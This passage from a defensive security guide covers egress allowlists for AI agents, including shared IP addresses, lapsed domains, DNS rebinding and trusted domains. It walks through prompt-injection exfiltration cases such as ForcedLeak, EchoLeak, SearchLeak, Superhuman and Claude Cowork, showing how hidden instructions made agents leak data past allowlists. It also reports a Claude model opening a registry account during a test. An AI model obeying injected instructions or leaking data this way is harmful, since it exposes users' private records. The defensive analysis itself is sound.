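A publisher can already reduce the risk of its address passing to another tenant by reserving the address, bringing its own block of addresses to the cloud, or using IPv6, a newer system with so many addresses that providers never need to reuse one. A firm that has to list an IP address should ask the publisher which of these measures it uses. It should also make its application authenticate the server before sending anything, for example by checking for a certificate the publisher supplied in advance. In the talk accompanying the 2025 paper, Pauley and colleagues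 advised cloud customers not to use public IP addresses for access control at all.

### When the right server has a different address

A fixed list can also block the correct server. If the invoice company moves its service to a new address and the firm's firewall still allows only the old one, every call to the approved service fails until somebody updates the list.

Content delivery networks make this more likely. A company such as Cloudflare receives traffic for its customers' sites on its own machines and passes it on, so the address that an outside firewall checks is Cloudflare's, not the site's. rig-research's *Pitfall* (2026) describes an engineering team that allowed traffic only to an address range Anthropic had published. The rule looked valid, but the team's calls to Anthropic's API went to Cloudflare addresses first, so the rule blocked all of them, and the team withdrew it the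 same day. This is one team's account of April 2026. Anthropic's *IP addresses* now lists fixed addresses for incoming connections, so the same rule might behave differently today.

An administrator could restore the service by allowing the content network's whole range, but this would also let the agent's code connect to every other site behind that network, including any that an attacker sets up there. For services like this, a hostname is a more precise allowlist entry than an IP address, despite the weaknesses of hostname checks.

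### Tool servers that admit callers by address

Some tool servers use an allowlist to decide which callers to admit. Speakeasy's *Network-level access* (2026) announced this feature for companies that build MCP servers on its platform. An administrator enters the address ranges of the company's networks, and Speakeasy refuses all other traffic before it reaches a tool. This is a sensible outer layer of defense for an internal server whose users all connect from the office, because it keeps most internet scanners away from a server that might have an unpatched flaw.

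The method works much less well when the caller is a hosted AI service, because the request comes from the AI company's machines, not the user's. Suppose the accounting firm runs its own ledger server and wants to use it from ChatGPT or Claude. It can allow the addresses that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, but those companies send other customers' requests from the same ranges. Anthropic states that it doesn't offer dedicated addresses for individual organisations. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* warns that an allowlist identifies traffic from OpenAI's network, "not a specific user or workspace". If the ledger server checks nothing else, a stranger with an account at the same AI company could connect to it.

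This kind of sharing is not unusual. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) looked for addresses whose traffic resembles that of many people at once, and found that cloud providers accounted for 14% of such traffic on IPv4 and 16% on IPv6. One example was a crawler that fetches web pages when people ask an AI chatbot about them. A site that blocks or trusts that crawler by its address makes the same decision for all of those people.

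Source addresses also change, and published lists lag behind. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its outgoing addresses, according to an incident report copied by IsDown (2026). Organisations that restrict GitHub access by address had connection failures for about 18 hours, until Anthropic reversed the change. In August a developer posting as msandersfresha, in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, listed seven addresses that were calling a ChatGPT app but were missing from OpenAI's published file. When another developer reported a similar problem in *Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json but seeing calls from other IPs*, a forum reply suggested allowing Microsoft's cloud ranges as well. That would allow far more addresses, since Microsoft's largest cloud region alone has 3.3 million by Pauley and colleagues' count, and anybody can rent a server there.

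Cloud squatting can affect this kind of list too. If a tool server admits a customer's cloud address and the customer later releases it, the next tenant passes the check. Pauley and colleagues knew of no real case and consider the attack very difficult, since the attacker must obtain the right address and find out which service accepts it. The attack becomes easier if one service admits many customers by address, because any of their old addresses will work. This corresponds to a larger m in the formula above.

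OpenAI has changed its advice on address filtering. A developer's question, *How stable is ChatGPT's published egress IP ranges for Apps?*, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation that described filtering as the only reliable way for a server to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT. OpenAI now recommends mutual TLS, in which both the caller and the server present certificates. To identify the person behind a request, it recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program limited access. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* says that OAuth is the only way for a server to tell its users apart, because Anthropic doesn't forward their IP addresses or user IDs.

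A firm can also avoid opening its server to the internet. With OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a program inside the firm's network connects out to OpenAI, collects requests and returns the answers. The server needs no public address, so the firm doesn't have to maintain a list of callers' addresses.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, identifies bots by a signature instead of their source address. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). They argue that address lists are especially confusing on clouds, where the platform owns an address but an agent's operator publishes it as its own, with little to connect the two claims.

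Under this scheme, the operator of an agent publishes its public keys at an HTTPS URL. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key and includes that URL in a header. The receiving server fetches the keys, verifies the signature and stores the keys for later requests. It can then allow, limit or block requests by URL, as it would by IP address. The operator can move to another cloud or replace its keys without losing its identity, because the URL stays the same.

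This solves the problem of moving addresses, because a stranger who rents an operator's old address can't produce the operator's signatures. It doesn't solve the problem of shared addresses. If an AI company signs every customer's requests with the same key, a valid signature identifies the company but not the customer. Meunier and Major say explicitly that a signature proves only that someone holding a key published at the URL signed the message, not who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether it has permission for the request. The ledger server would still need OAuth to identify the user.

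The minimum signature also protects tool calls poorly. It covers the name of the receiving server but not the path or body of the request, so anyone who obtains a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same server until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. In MCP, the tool's name and arguments are in the body, so a signature on a harmless lookup would also be valid on a deletion. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, so leaks are more likely to come from proxies or careless logging. An operator can prevent a signature from being reused with a different body by also signing a digest (a short fingerprint) of the body, but the draft makes this optional because most automated traffic is simple page requests with no body.

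The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its URL, but servers that have stored a copy may accept it until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. Meunier and Major published this version in September 2026 as a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most internet standards, and the details may still change.

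Web Bot Auth identifies callers to servers, so the accounting firm's agent can't use it to check whether it has reached the right invoice service. It also makes the caller's identity depend on who controls the URL where the keys are published, instead of who holds the IP address. Whoever controls that URL can publish new keys and sign as the operator, so the operator keeps its identity only as long as it keeps the domain name.

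## Domain names that expire or point somewhere new

A domain name identifies a publisher better than an IP address does, because the publisher can keep the name when it changes machines. If the invoice company moves to another cloud, the accounting firm's allowlist stays correct. A name is also harder to lose by accident. A cloud provider can reissue a released address within the hour. But a lapsed name under a general ending such as .com normally goes through several grace periods, totaling about 80 days, before someone else can register it (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, 2026).

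Control of a name still depends on a chain of accounts. *Domijn* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) describes how a registry runs each domain ending and registrars sell names under it. The customer logs in to the registrar's website to choose the nameservers, the machines that answer DNS queries about the name. A stranger can gain control if the customer stops paying for the registration, leaves a record pointing at a cloud service it has given up, or has the password to one of these accounts stolen.

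### Lapsed registrations

If nobody renews a domain's registration, the registry eventually deletes it, and anyone can then register the name. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* reports that previously used domains made up 20% of new registrations in the first half of 2026, or about 65,000 a day. Many buyers probably have ordinary reasons, but attackers buy old names too, partly because filtering software may rate a domain with a long history as low risk.

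References to an expired domain can remain in use for years. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign, first reported in 2022, in which attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from the domain, which the attackers used to steal card details.

The measurements most relevant to an agent's allowlist come from older systems that check who controls a domain and store the result. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call a stored result a "zombie" if the domain's registration has since ended. They dated each registration by combining the registries' public lookup service with daily lists of active domains and their own daily scans. When the lookup service gave no clear answer, they assumed that a gap of 80 days or more meant the registry had deleted the name.

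One of these systems is Maven Central, a public repository of Java software. A publisher proves once that it controls example.com and can then publish under com.example indefinitely. Of 31,853 such namespaces, 15% were zombies, with a median age of 3.5 years. In 214 of them, somebody released new versions after the domain had been registered again. The study doesn't establish whether any of those versions was malicious.

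Systems that recheck domains have far fewer zombies. Certificates expire on a fixed date, and about 2.7% of those for newly registered domains were zombies. A cryptocurrency naming service had none because it rechecks the domain at every use.

An ordinary allowlist works like Maven Central in that the firm checks a domain once and the entry never expires. The 15% figure isn't an estimate for allowlists, because it built up over about 20 years and a company with paying customers has more reason to renew its domain than a hobbyist with an old Java library. The comparison still suggests giving each entry an end date or rechecking the name on every connection. The same advice applies to registries that verify publishers by domain.

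### ForcedLeak

In 2025, an expired domain made it possible to extract customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Salesforce stores companies' sales records, and its Web-to-Lead feature creates a new record when someone submits a form on a company's public website. When an employee later asks the agent about that record, the model reads text that a stranger wrote.

The security company Noma found the flaw and named it ForcedLeak. According to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum as *ForcedLeak*, its researchers hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. The other fields they examined accept 40 to 80. When an employee made a routine request about the record, the model followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's. It looked up the email addresses of other sales leads and returned an answer containing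 an image whose URL included them. Displaying the answer would send the email addresses to whoever ran the image's server.

Salesforce's pages had a defence against this, a content security policy listing the domains from which a browser may load images. In effect, the browser enforced an egress allowlist, which would have blocked a server at a domain Salesforce had never approved. But the list included `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the data on its own server.

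The list was originally correct, but it failed because Salesforce assumed that a domain it had once trusted still had a trusted owner. Noma argues that the theft "would have been impossible" without the expired domain. That may be an overstatement, because the same list allowed every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers can host their own files.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. According to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025), Salesforce began enforcing a stricter allowlist on 8 September. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma sells security products for AI agents, so it had a reason to publicise the case, but Salesforce confirmed the vulnerability. The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and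 mention no theft by criminals.

To fix the problem, Salesforce regained the domain and, as Willison (2025) notes in a post also titled *ForcedLeak*, corrected its list of image sources. It then added a control named Trusted URLs. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce removes any URL that isn't on the trusted list from the agent's answers before displaying them. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* adds that each customer's administrators must list the outside domains their agents need.

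Trusted URLs closes a gap in the old policy, which limited only where a browser could load images from. The new control also covers links the agent writes and addresses it calls. But it is still a list of domains, and none of these accounts describes a check on who owns a listed domain today. If a customer approves a supplier's domain and the supplier lets it lapse, a new owner could receive data in the same way. Every customer now has a list, so there are also more entries to maintain. Salesforce fairly describes the control as "defense-in-depth" for use after a prompt injection has succeeded.

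### Abandoned subdomain records

A stranger can also take over part of a domain that its owner renews on time. Suppose the invoice company once ran a trial server at test.invoices.example. It hosted the server on a cloud platform under a name it had chosen there, and added a DNS record pointing test.invoices.example to that name. After the trial, the company deleted the server but forgot to remove the DNS record. If the platform lets another customer claim the abandoned name, test.invoices.example will lead to that customer's server. Security researchers call this a subdomain takeover. An attacker can often request a specific name from a platform, whereas getting a specific IP address means requesting random ones until it comes up.

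The accounting firm is safe if its list contains only `mcp.invoices.example`, but if its administrator used the wildcard `*.invoices.example` to save work, the firm has already approved the stranger's server.

Records like this are a small share of all DNS records. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) examined 89 million subdomains of the million most popular domains and found about 1,000 dangling ones, or roughly one in 89,000. It looked for takeovers through content delivery networks, so a count that included every kind of cloud service would probably be higher. The low rate protects a firm less than it seems to, because an attacker can scan for vulnerable names and use whichever turn up.

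Owners can be slow to notice a hijack. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) measured how long hijacks lasted, from the first abusive page until the owner corrected the DNS record. Owners fixed many of them within 15 days, but more than a third lasted longer than 65 days, and some lasted over a year. The number of domains under attackers' control at any one time rose through 2022 and 2023.

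### Hijacked accounts

Anyone who can log in to the invoice company's registrar account can change the domain's nameservers and send the firm's tool calls to another machine. That machine could forward each call to the real server and return the real answer, so the bookkeeper would still get the right invoices while a stranger read the requests.

Van Hove and colleagues tested how well registrars protect these accounts. They registered domains at ten popular registrars and resellers for .nl, the Dutch ending, and tried to break into their own accounts in late 2024 and early 2025. All ten offered a second login step with a short-lived numerical code, but only two required one. Eight set no per-account limit on wrong guesses at the code. Three of those eight blocked the IP address the guesses came from, but the researchers got around the block by changing their address.

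The companies' staff did better. The researchers phoned four companies, posing as a customer who couldn't receive a password reset, and none gave them access. A 2017 study, by contrast, had found that people could arrange a lot by phone.

Van Hove and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 8% of the Dutch domains in their sample have a working password available online from an earlier leak. The range is rough because they calculated it from published rates of leaks and password reuse, without trying any real customer's password. They chose the Netherlands because it scores well on international measures of cybersecurity, so accounts elsewhere may be less secure.

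In July 2024, attackers were widely reported to have hijacked cryptocurrency domains at the registrar Squarespace. DomainTools' *Web3-Related Domain Takeovers* (2024) released DNS records for the sites involved so that others could investigate.

### Why the certificate check still passes

The new controller of a domain name can get a valid certificate for it. Someone who buys the lapsed name or breaks into the registrar account passes the certificate authority's test because they control the domain. Someone who takes over a subdomain can often pass too, by using the web server behind the name. The agent application then makes a properly encrypted connection to the new controller and gives no warning, even though the firm reviewed the name when someone else controlled it.

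The previous owner may also still hold a working certificate. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains over about six months and found 675,000 that were still valid when the domain's registration ended. Half of these stayed valid for at least another 75 days, and certificate authorities revoked only 4.3% of them early. In about 7,300 cases, a server was still presenting the old certificate after someone re-registered the domain.

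This is a smaller danger for the accounting firm, because the old owner would also need a way to divert the firm's traffic. Industry rules will cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029, which will shorten the overlap but won't stop a new owner from getting a certificate on the first day.

### Expiry monitoring, registry lock and periodic review

The accounting firm can look up invoices.example in public registration data, which usually include the dates the current registration began and expires. The grace periods total 80 days, so a weekly check gives the firm about eleven chances to notice a lapse and phone the company. The firm can have less time than that, since some registrars sell expired names before the grace periods end.

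The firm can also use the start date to automatically block any domain whose current registration began after the firm approved the name. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a similar policy for websites that blocks requests to newly registered domains. That policy could be adapted to catch re-registered ones.

Expiry monitoring wouldn't reveal a sale, because a domain can change owners without a new registration date. It would also miss a hijacked account or an abandoned subdomain. Some country registries, including Germany's, don't publish the registration date.

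A registry lock is meant to protect a domain when an account is hijacked. Under the Dutch version, the registry phones a named person to confirm a change before making it, so a thief with only the registrar password couldn't move the domain or replace its nameservers. But only the publisher can arrange a lock, and van Hove and colleagues found that none of their ten providers were on the Dutch registry's list of those that support it. A lock also doesn't stop a domain from expiring over an unpaid bill, and it doesn't protect individual records kept with a separate DNS provider, because the registry isn't involved when those change.

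Periodic review can catch any of these problems, but often late. If control of a name is equally likely to change on any day and the reviewer notices the change, a yearly review leaves the bad entry in place for six months on average, and a quarterly one for about six weeks. But a person reading Salesforce's list would have had little reason to doubt `my-salesforce-cms.com` without looking up its registration. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that lapses cluster just after the anniversaries of a domain's registration, especially the first. The firm would therefore learn more by checking each name shortly after its own anniversary than by reviewing the whole list every January.

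For abandoned subdomains, the best protection is to list exact hostnames instead of wildcards.

### DNS rebinding and trust in the local machine

In DNS rebinding, an attacker uses their own domain and changes the IP address it resolves to after a program checks the name but before it connects. Rebinding threatens egress proxies such as the one in Codex. It also works against web browsers, where it exposed tool servers on users' own machines.

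A computer can connect to itself at the address 127.0.0.1, or "localhost". Other machines can't reach a program that listens only there, so developers often don't require a login and assume every request comes from the user. But the user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs code from every website the user visits.

Browsers normally restrict that code with the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading data from another. Itach and Luz (2026), of Oasis Security, explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that the policy compares hostnames and ignores IP addresses. If the attacker points their domain to 127.0.0.1 after the page loads, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. The page can then call the server's tools and read the results.

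The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification warned about this in November and required servers to validate the Origin header, which identifies the site a browser request came from, but many implementations didn't. The protocol's Java kit had no such check before version 1.0.0, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*. The TypeScript kit's protection was off by default, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66414* reports. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) describes the flaw in the Rust kit and lists related advisories for Python and Go, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118* covers Ruby. Developers who built a local server on one of these kits could inherit the flaw without writing any faulty code.

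The damage depends on the tools. According to OSV, local servers often give access to files and command shells, so a malicious page might be able to run any code on the user's machine. Servers that use stdio aren't affected, because they have no network port for a browser to reach.

Itach and Luz found a related flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for running the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox. It involved the same mistaken trust, but the exposed program was a model server, Ollama, rather than a tool server. NemoClaw had configured Ollama to accept connections from every network the machine was on, because the sandbox couldn't reach it at 127.0.0.1. In that configuration, Ollama skipped one of its two checks on incoming requests, and rebinding defeated the other. A single visit to a malicious page could add hidden instructions to the model that would persist into later conversations.

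Nvidia patched the NemoClaw flaw on 25 August 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that "local" describes where the model runs, while "private" describes who can reach it (*Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, 2026).

Several defences work, each at a different point:

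- **Checking the resolved address.** An egress proxy that connects only to the address it checked protects the programs that use it, but the user's browser usually isn't one of them.
- **Checking the request headers.** The Host header contains the name the browser used to reach the server. During rebinding, that is the attacker's domain, and code on the page can't change it. Since version 1.4.0, the Rust kit has by default refused any request whose Host isn't a local name or address. OSV says that this is enough to block the attack, with an Origin check as a second layer.
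- **Authenticating local connections.** The server can require a secret that the agent application has and a website doesn't.

A server has to check headers against a fixed list. Ollama's remaining check only compared Origin with Host, which matched because both contained the attacker's domain. A list that accepts everything by default gives no protection until someone changes it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server whose developers added lists of permitted hosts and origins. To avoid breaking existing installations, they set both lists to accept everything by default and added a warning at start-up.

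HTTPS protects the remote invoice server against a similar switch. If someone redirected mcp.invoices.example to another machine without controlling the name, that machine would have no valid certificate for it. Many local servers use plain HTTP, so they lack this protection.

Authentication is the strongest defence for a local server, because header checks rely on the caller being a browser. Another program on the machine can set the Host and Origin headers to any value. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires servers to validate Origin but, like the 2024 version, only recommends that they authenticate connections.

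## Trusted domains that anyone can publish on

Approving an address also assumes that the reviewed party controls everything sent and received there. This can be false even if the domain has never changed owners. For example, GitHub owns github.com, but an agent allowed to connect there can read text from any GitHub user and send data to any of them.

### What strangers can publish and receive

An attacker can use a shared domain in both directions. Text published there can start a prompt injection when an agent reads it, and an account there can collect the data an agent sends. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes the risks of several domains that firms often approve for coding agents:

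| Service | What a stranger can publish | What a stranger can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as `github.com` | Code and documents, including hidden instructions | Files the agent uploads to a public repository |
| Package registry, such as `registry.npmjs.org` | Packages, which may be malicious | Data the agent publishes inside a package |
| Documents and forms, such as `docs.google.com` | Documents and forms | Answers submitted to the stranger's form |
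| Cloud hosting, such as `*.amazonaws.com` | Files or a whole website | Uploads, and a log of the URLs the agent requests |

Many of these services require a login to upload, but that doesn't stop the attack, because the injected text can include a key to the attacker's account. An agent may also open an account itself, as a Claude model did on a public package registry during a 2026 test that Sophos describes.

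A reviewed tool server can also pass on text written by strangers, as the invoice server does with suppliers' notes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub tool that passes malware checks but shows the model a README (a project's introductory page) in which a stranger has planted instructions.

### Cloud wildcards

Suppose the invoice company stores invoices as PDFs in Microsoft's cloud storage, at `invoicefiles.blob.core.windows.net`, and the accounting firm's agent runs a script to download them. The firm's administrator adds `*.blob.core.windows.net` to the egress allowlist so that the script will keep working if the company opens a second storage account.

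Every customer of Microsoft's storage service gets a name under `blob.core.windows.net` and chooses the first part of it. An attacker can open an account called `files4821` and receive `files4821.blob.core.windows.net`, which matches the firm's entry. The attacker doesn't need to steal anything or wait for a registration to lapse, because the firm has approved every customer of the service.

The entry `*.invoices.example` looks just as broad but carries less risk, because the invoice company decides who gets each subdomain. An administrator can't tell this from the pattern and has to know whether the parent domain's owner gives subdomains to the public.

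Some firms have such an entry without choosing it, because Docker's Balanced preset includes this wildcard. PromptArmor advises approving only the tenant name an agent needs. It gives the same advice for virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, because an attacker can rent one and choose its name.

### URLs that carry data, and redirects

The ForcedLeak case showed that an agent can leak data by requesting a URL, without uploading a file. Web servers commonly log the whole URL of each request, including any private data the model has put in it.

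Agent applications often make such requests automatically, to display an image or preview a link. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested this on an agent that previews URLs. Malicious instructions caused an unintended request about 89% of the time, and a safety check that read only the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The tests used a local research system, so the rate could be quite different in a commercial product with its own filters.

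An allowlist should stop these requests when they go to an unknown domain, but a redirect can get around it. Many sites have redirect links, where the server replies with a second address and the browser or agent goes there. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if a safety check examines only the first domain, an attacker can use a trusted site's redirect to send the agent to their own site.

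In December 2024 the security company Tenable reported that ChatGPT's link check always approved bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the sites they list, so anyone whose site was in Bing's index had an approved link to it. The flaw was still open when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red.

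When a program behind an egress proxy follows a redirect, it has to ask the proxy for a new connection, so the proxy can check the second hostname too. But if the trusted service fetches the second address itself, the connection starts on the service's own machines, where neither the user's browser nor the firm's proxy can block it. More generally, encrypted traffic may end up somewhere other than the hostname that was checked.

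### Two leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search an employee's emails, files and calendar. Like Salesforce, Microsoft uses a content security policy to limit where images in Copilot's answers can come from. Researchers have twice got data past that policy through a Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses on request.

The security company Aim Labs found the first flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025. An attacker could exploit it just by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the material it needed and followed instructions hidden in the email. Its answer included an image whose URL contained private data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from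 an outsider led the model to use data the outsider had no right to see.

The policy would have stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed `*.teams.microsoft.com`, as Willison notes, and a preview service there fetched whatever address a request contained. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker. The policy relied on requests to a Microsoft host ending at Microsoft. Microsoft controlled the host, but an outsider could choose where it connected next.

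Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and customers can reportedly now keep external messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Both changes make an injection less likely to succeed, but neither stops a trusted domain from forwarding data.

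A year later, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, found another such domain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three flaws that together let an attacker take data after a single click:

- Copilot's search page treated the search text in a link as instructions to the model.
- A filter made images in the answer harmless, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then, the browser had already requested the image.
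- The image policy allowed `*.bing.com`, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetched a picture from any address it received.

In the demonstration, Bing's servers sent the researchers the subject line of an email. Subject lines often include login codes. Copilot could also search meeting notes and company files.

The victim clicked a link to a real Microsoft domain, which URL filters were unlikely to flag (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack therefore relied on a trusted address both to get the instructions in and to get the data out.

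Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers. Varonis presented a proof of concept, and there was no sign of real attacks. Varonis doesn't say which of the three flaws Microsoft repaired. Repairing any one of them would have broken this attack, but only a change to the image policy or to Bing would stop another injection from sending data out by the same route.

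Varonis advises security teams to check their allowlists for domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. This is harder than checking who owns a domain, because any service that previews links, translates web pages or imports files from a URL might do it, and you can't tell from the domain name.

### The right domain and the wrong account

Data can also reach an attacker without leaving the trusted domain. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email application whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain hosts Google Forms, where a form's owner can create a link that submits an answer as soon as someone opens it.

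A malicious email led Superhuman's AI to use such a link as an image address, with text from the user's other emails filled in as the form's answer. The browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image. The data went to Google, as the policy allowed, and Google stored it for the form's owner. PromptArmor's researchers obtained the full contents of several emails from one AI response, and parts of more than 40 from another. They reported the flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and released a first fix the day after.

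Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own domain. The default network setting for Claude's code-running tool was called "Package managers only", but it also allowed api.anthropic.com, the domain through which programs use Claude. All API customers share that hostname, and a secret key in each request identifies the account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed in October 2025 that injected instructions could supply an attacker's key and make Claude upload the user's data to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour, and five days later said that it should not have.

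The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the agent uploading confidential real estate files in the same way, without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, a small Claude model. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records, although it is better at resisting injections.

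According to Anthropic, the proxy let the request through because the hostname was approved, so "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The company had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that anyone can reach there, including uploads to other people's accounts.

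To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests carrying the token issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't check this on its servers, because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's requests there.

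### OpenAI's public-URL check

OpenAI's January 2026 post describes a different test for ChatGPT, which looks at the exact URL instead of the reputation of the site:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the URLs of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. Before an agent automatically loads a page or image, the system looks for that exact URL in the crawler's records.
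3. If the URL is there, the agent can load it.
4. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who can decide whether to open the link.

Embrace The Red adds that ChatGPT also appears to accept any URL the user has typed into the conversation.

Suppose a note hidden on a supplier's invoice tells the agent to load an image from a URL that includes the firm's bank balance. The agent has to write a new URL using the firm's private records. The crawler is very unlikely to have seen that URL, so the agent doesn't load it automatically. This check would probably have stopped the image requests in both Copilot cases and in Superhuman, because private data made each URL new even though its domain was trusted.

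A small leak remains, because an agent can reveal something by its choice of public pages. Embrace The Red points out that an attacker with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, could have the agent spell out a word by visiting them in order. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the check, according to the same post. A choice among n pages conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, so k visits convey at most

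k × log₂ n bits

With 36 pages, each visit conveys about 5.2 bits, or one character. An attacker could get a six-character login code in six visits but would need about 1.5 million visits for a one-megabyte ledger. With 4,096 pages, the ledger would still take about 670,000 visits. The check therefore makes bulk theft through URLs impractical but doesn't fully protect short secrets.

Spelling out data across several requests is also unreliable, because the requests may arrive out of order and browsers may not repeat a request for a page they have stored. In *Silent Egress*, splitting data this way cut the study's measure of first-attempt leaks by 73%. Embrace The Red suggests making the attack harder by preventing an agent from visiting the same URL twice in a session.

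A flaw in Claude showed that this type of leak can work in practice. Claude's web fetch tool could open only exact URLs that the user had entered, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that used such links to make Claude spell out information one letter at a time, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which blocked the attack but also prevented an ordinary way of browsing. OpenAI's check would make this attack harder, because the attacker would first have to get the pages into the crawler's index.

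OpenAI doesn't promise that a page with a public URL is accurate or free of malicious instructions. A public README containing a prompt injection would pass the URL check. The check also covers only data in the URL, so it would not have protected the files that Cowork sent in the body of a request. Agents send the arguments of a tool call the same way.

The check also has to run everywhere a product loads links. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI had left an earlier version of the check out of its Mac and iPhone apps. PromptArmor describes a customer's application that blocked a malicious image, but OpenAI's own log viewer loaded the image when someone opened the record of the conversation.

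The method's main drawback is that it interrupts users with warnings about some harmless URLs, because a crawler won't have seen a page that went online a minute ago, a private document or a personal download link. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings from a strict site list train people to click through without thinking. Its own warnings could do the same, and its post gives no figures on how often they appear. The method also requires an index of the public web, which an accounting firm can't build for itself. OpenAI has since released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests more strictly (Willison, 2026).

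### Narrower rules for shared domains

A firm that runs its own egress proxy can narrow an entry in several ways, depending on how the service separates its customers.

Listing exact tenant names works when each customer has a separate hostname. Replacing the wildcard with `invoicefiles.blob.core.windows.net` blocks the attacker's storage account with no extra work, although the firm then depends on the invoice company keeping that name. This doesn't work for github.com, docs.google.com or api.anthropic.com, where all customers share one hostname.

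Path rules can separate customers on some of those sites. GitHub puts the account name first in the path, so a firm could allow one publisher's repositories and block the rest, though strangers may still be able to post comments on the allowed ones. A path rule would also have helped Superhuman, which could have allowed documents on docs.google.com but not forms. It would not have helped Cowork much, because uploads to the attacker's account and the user's account go to the same path.

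A proxy can read a URL's path only if it decrypts the traffic, and some programs don't work with a proxy that does. Docker's *Network policies* describes a bypass for these programs, but the proxy can't inspect requests that use it.

Read-only rules allow HTTP GET requests, which fetch data, and block requests that send data, which usually use POST. These rules stop an agent from uploading a file to GitHub or publishing a package, but they don't stop it from leaking data through URLs. The Superhuman attack submitted a form with a GET request, and both Copilot attacks used requests for images. Read-only rules also break any service that needs POST for ordinary work, including Anthropic's API and remote MCP servers.

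Account-bound credentials, the method Anthropic chose for Cowork, work for services where a key identifies the customer. The proxy has to recognise each service's keys, so the firm needs a separate rule for every service. These rules have no effect on a form that accepts answers from anyone. They also don't stop an agent from using the firm's own GitHub account to post the ledger in a public repository, where the attacker can read it without logging in.

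The best combination depends on the agent's job. For the script that downloads invoices, the firm can allow only GET requests to one storage account. A coding agent that publishes its work on GitHub needs permission to upload, so its proxy should accept only the firm's credentials, which should not let it create public repositories.

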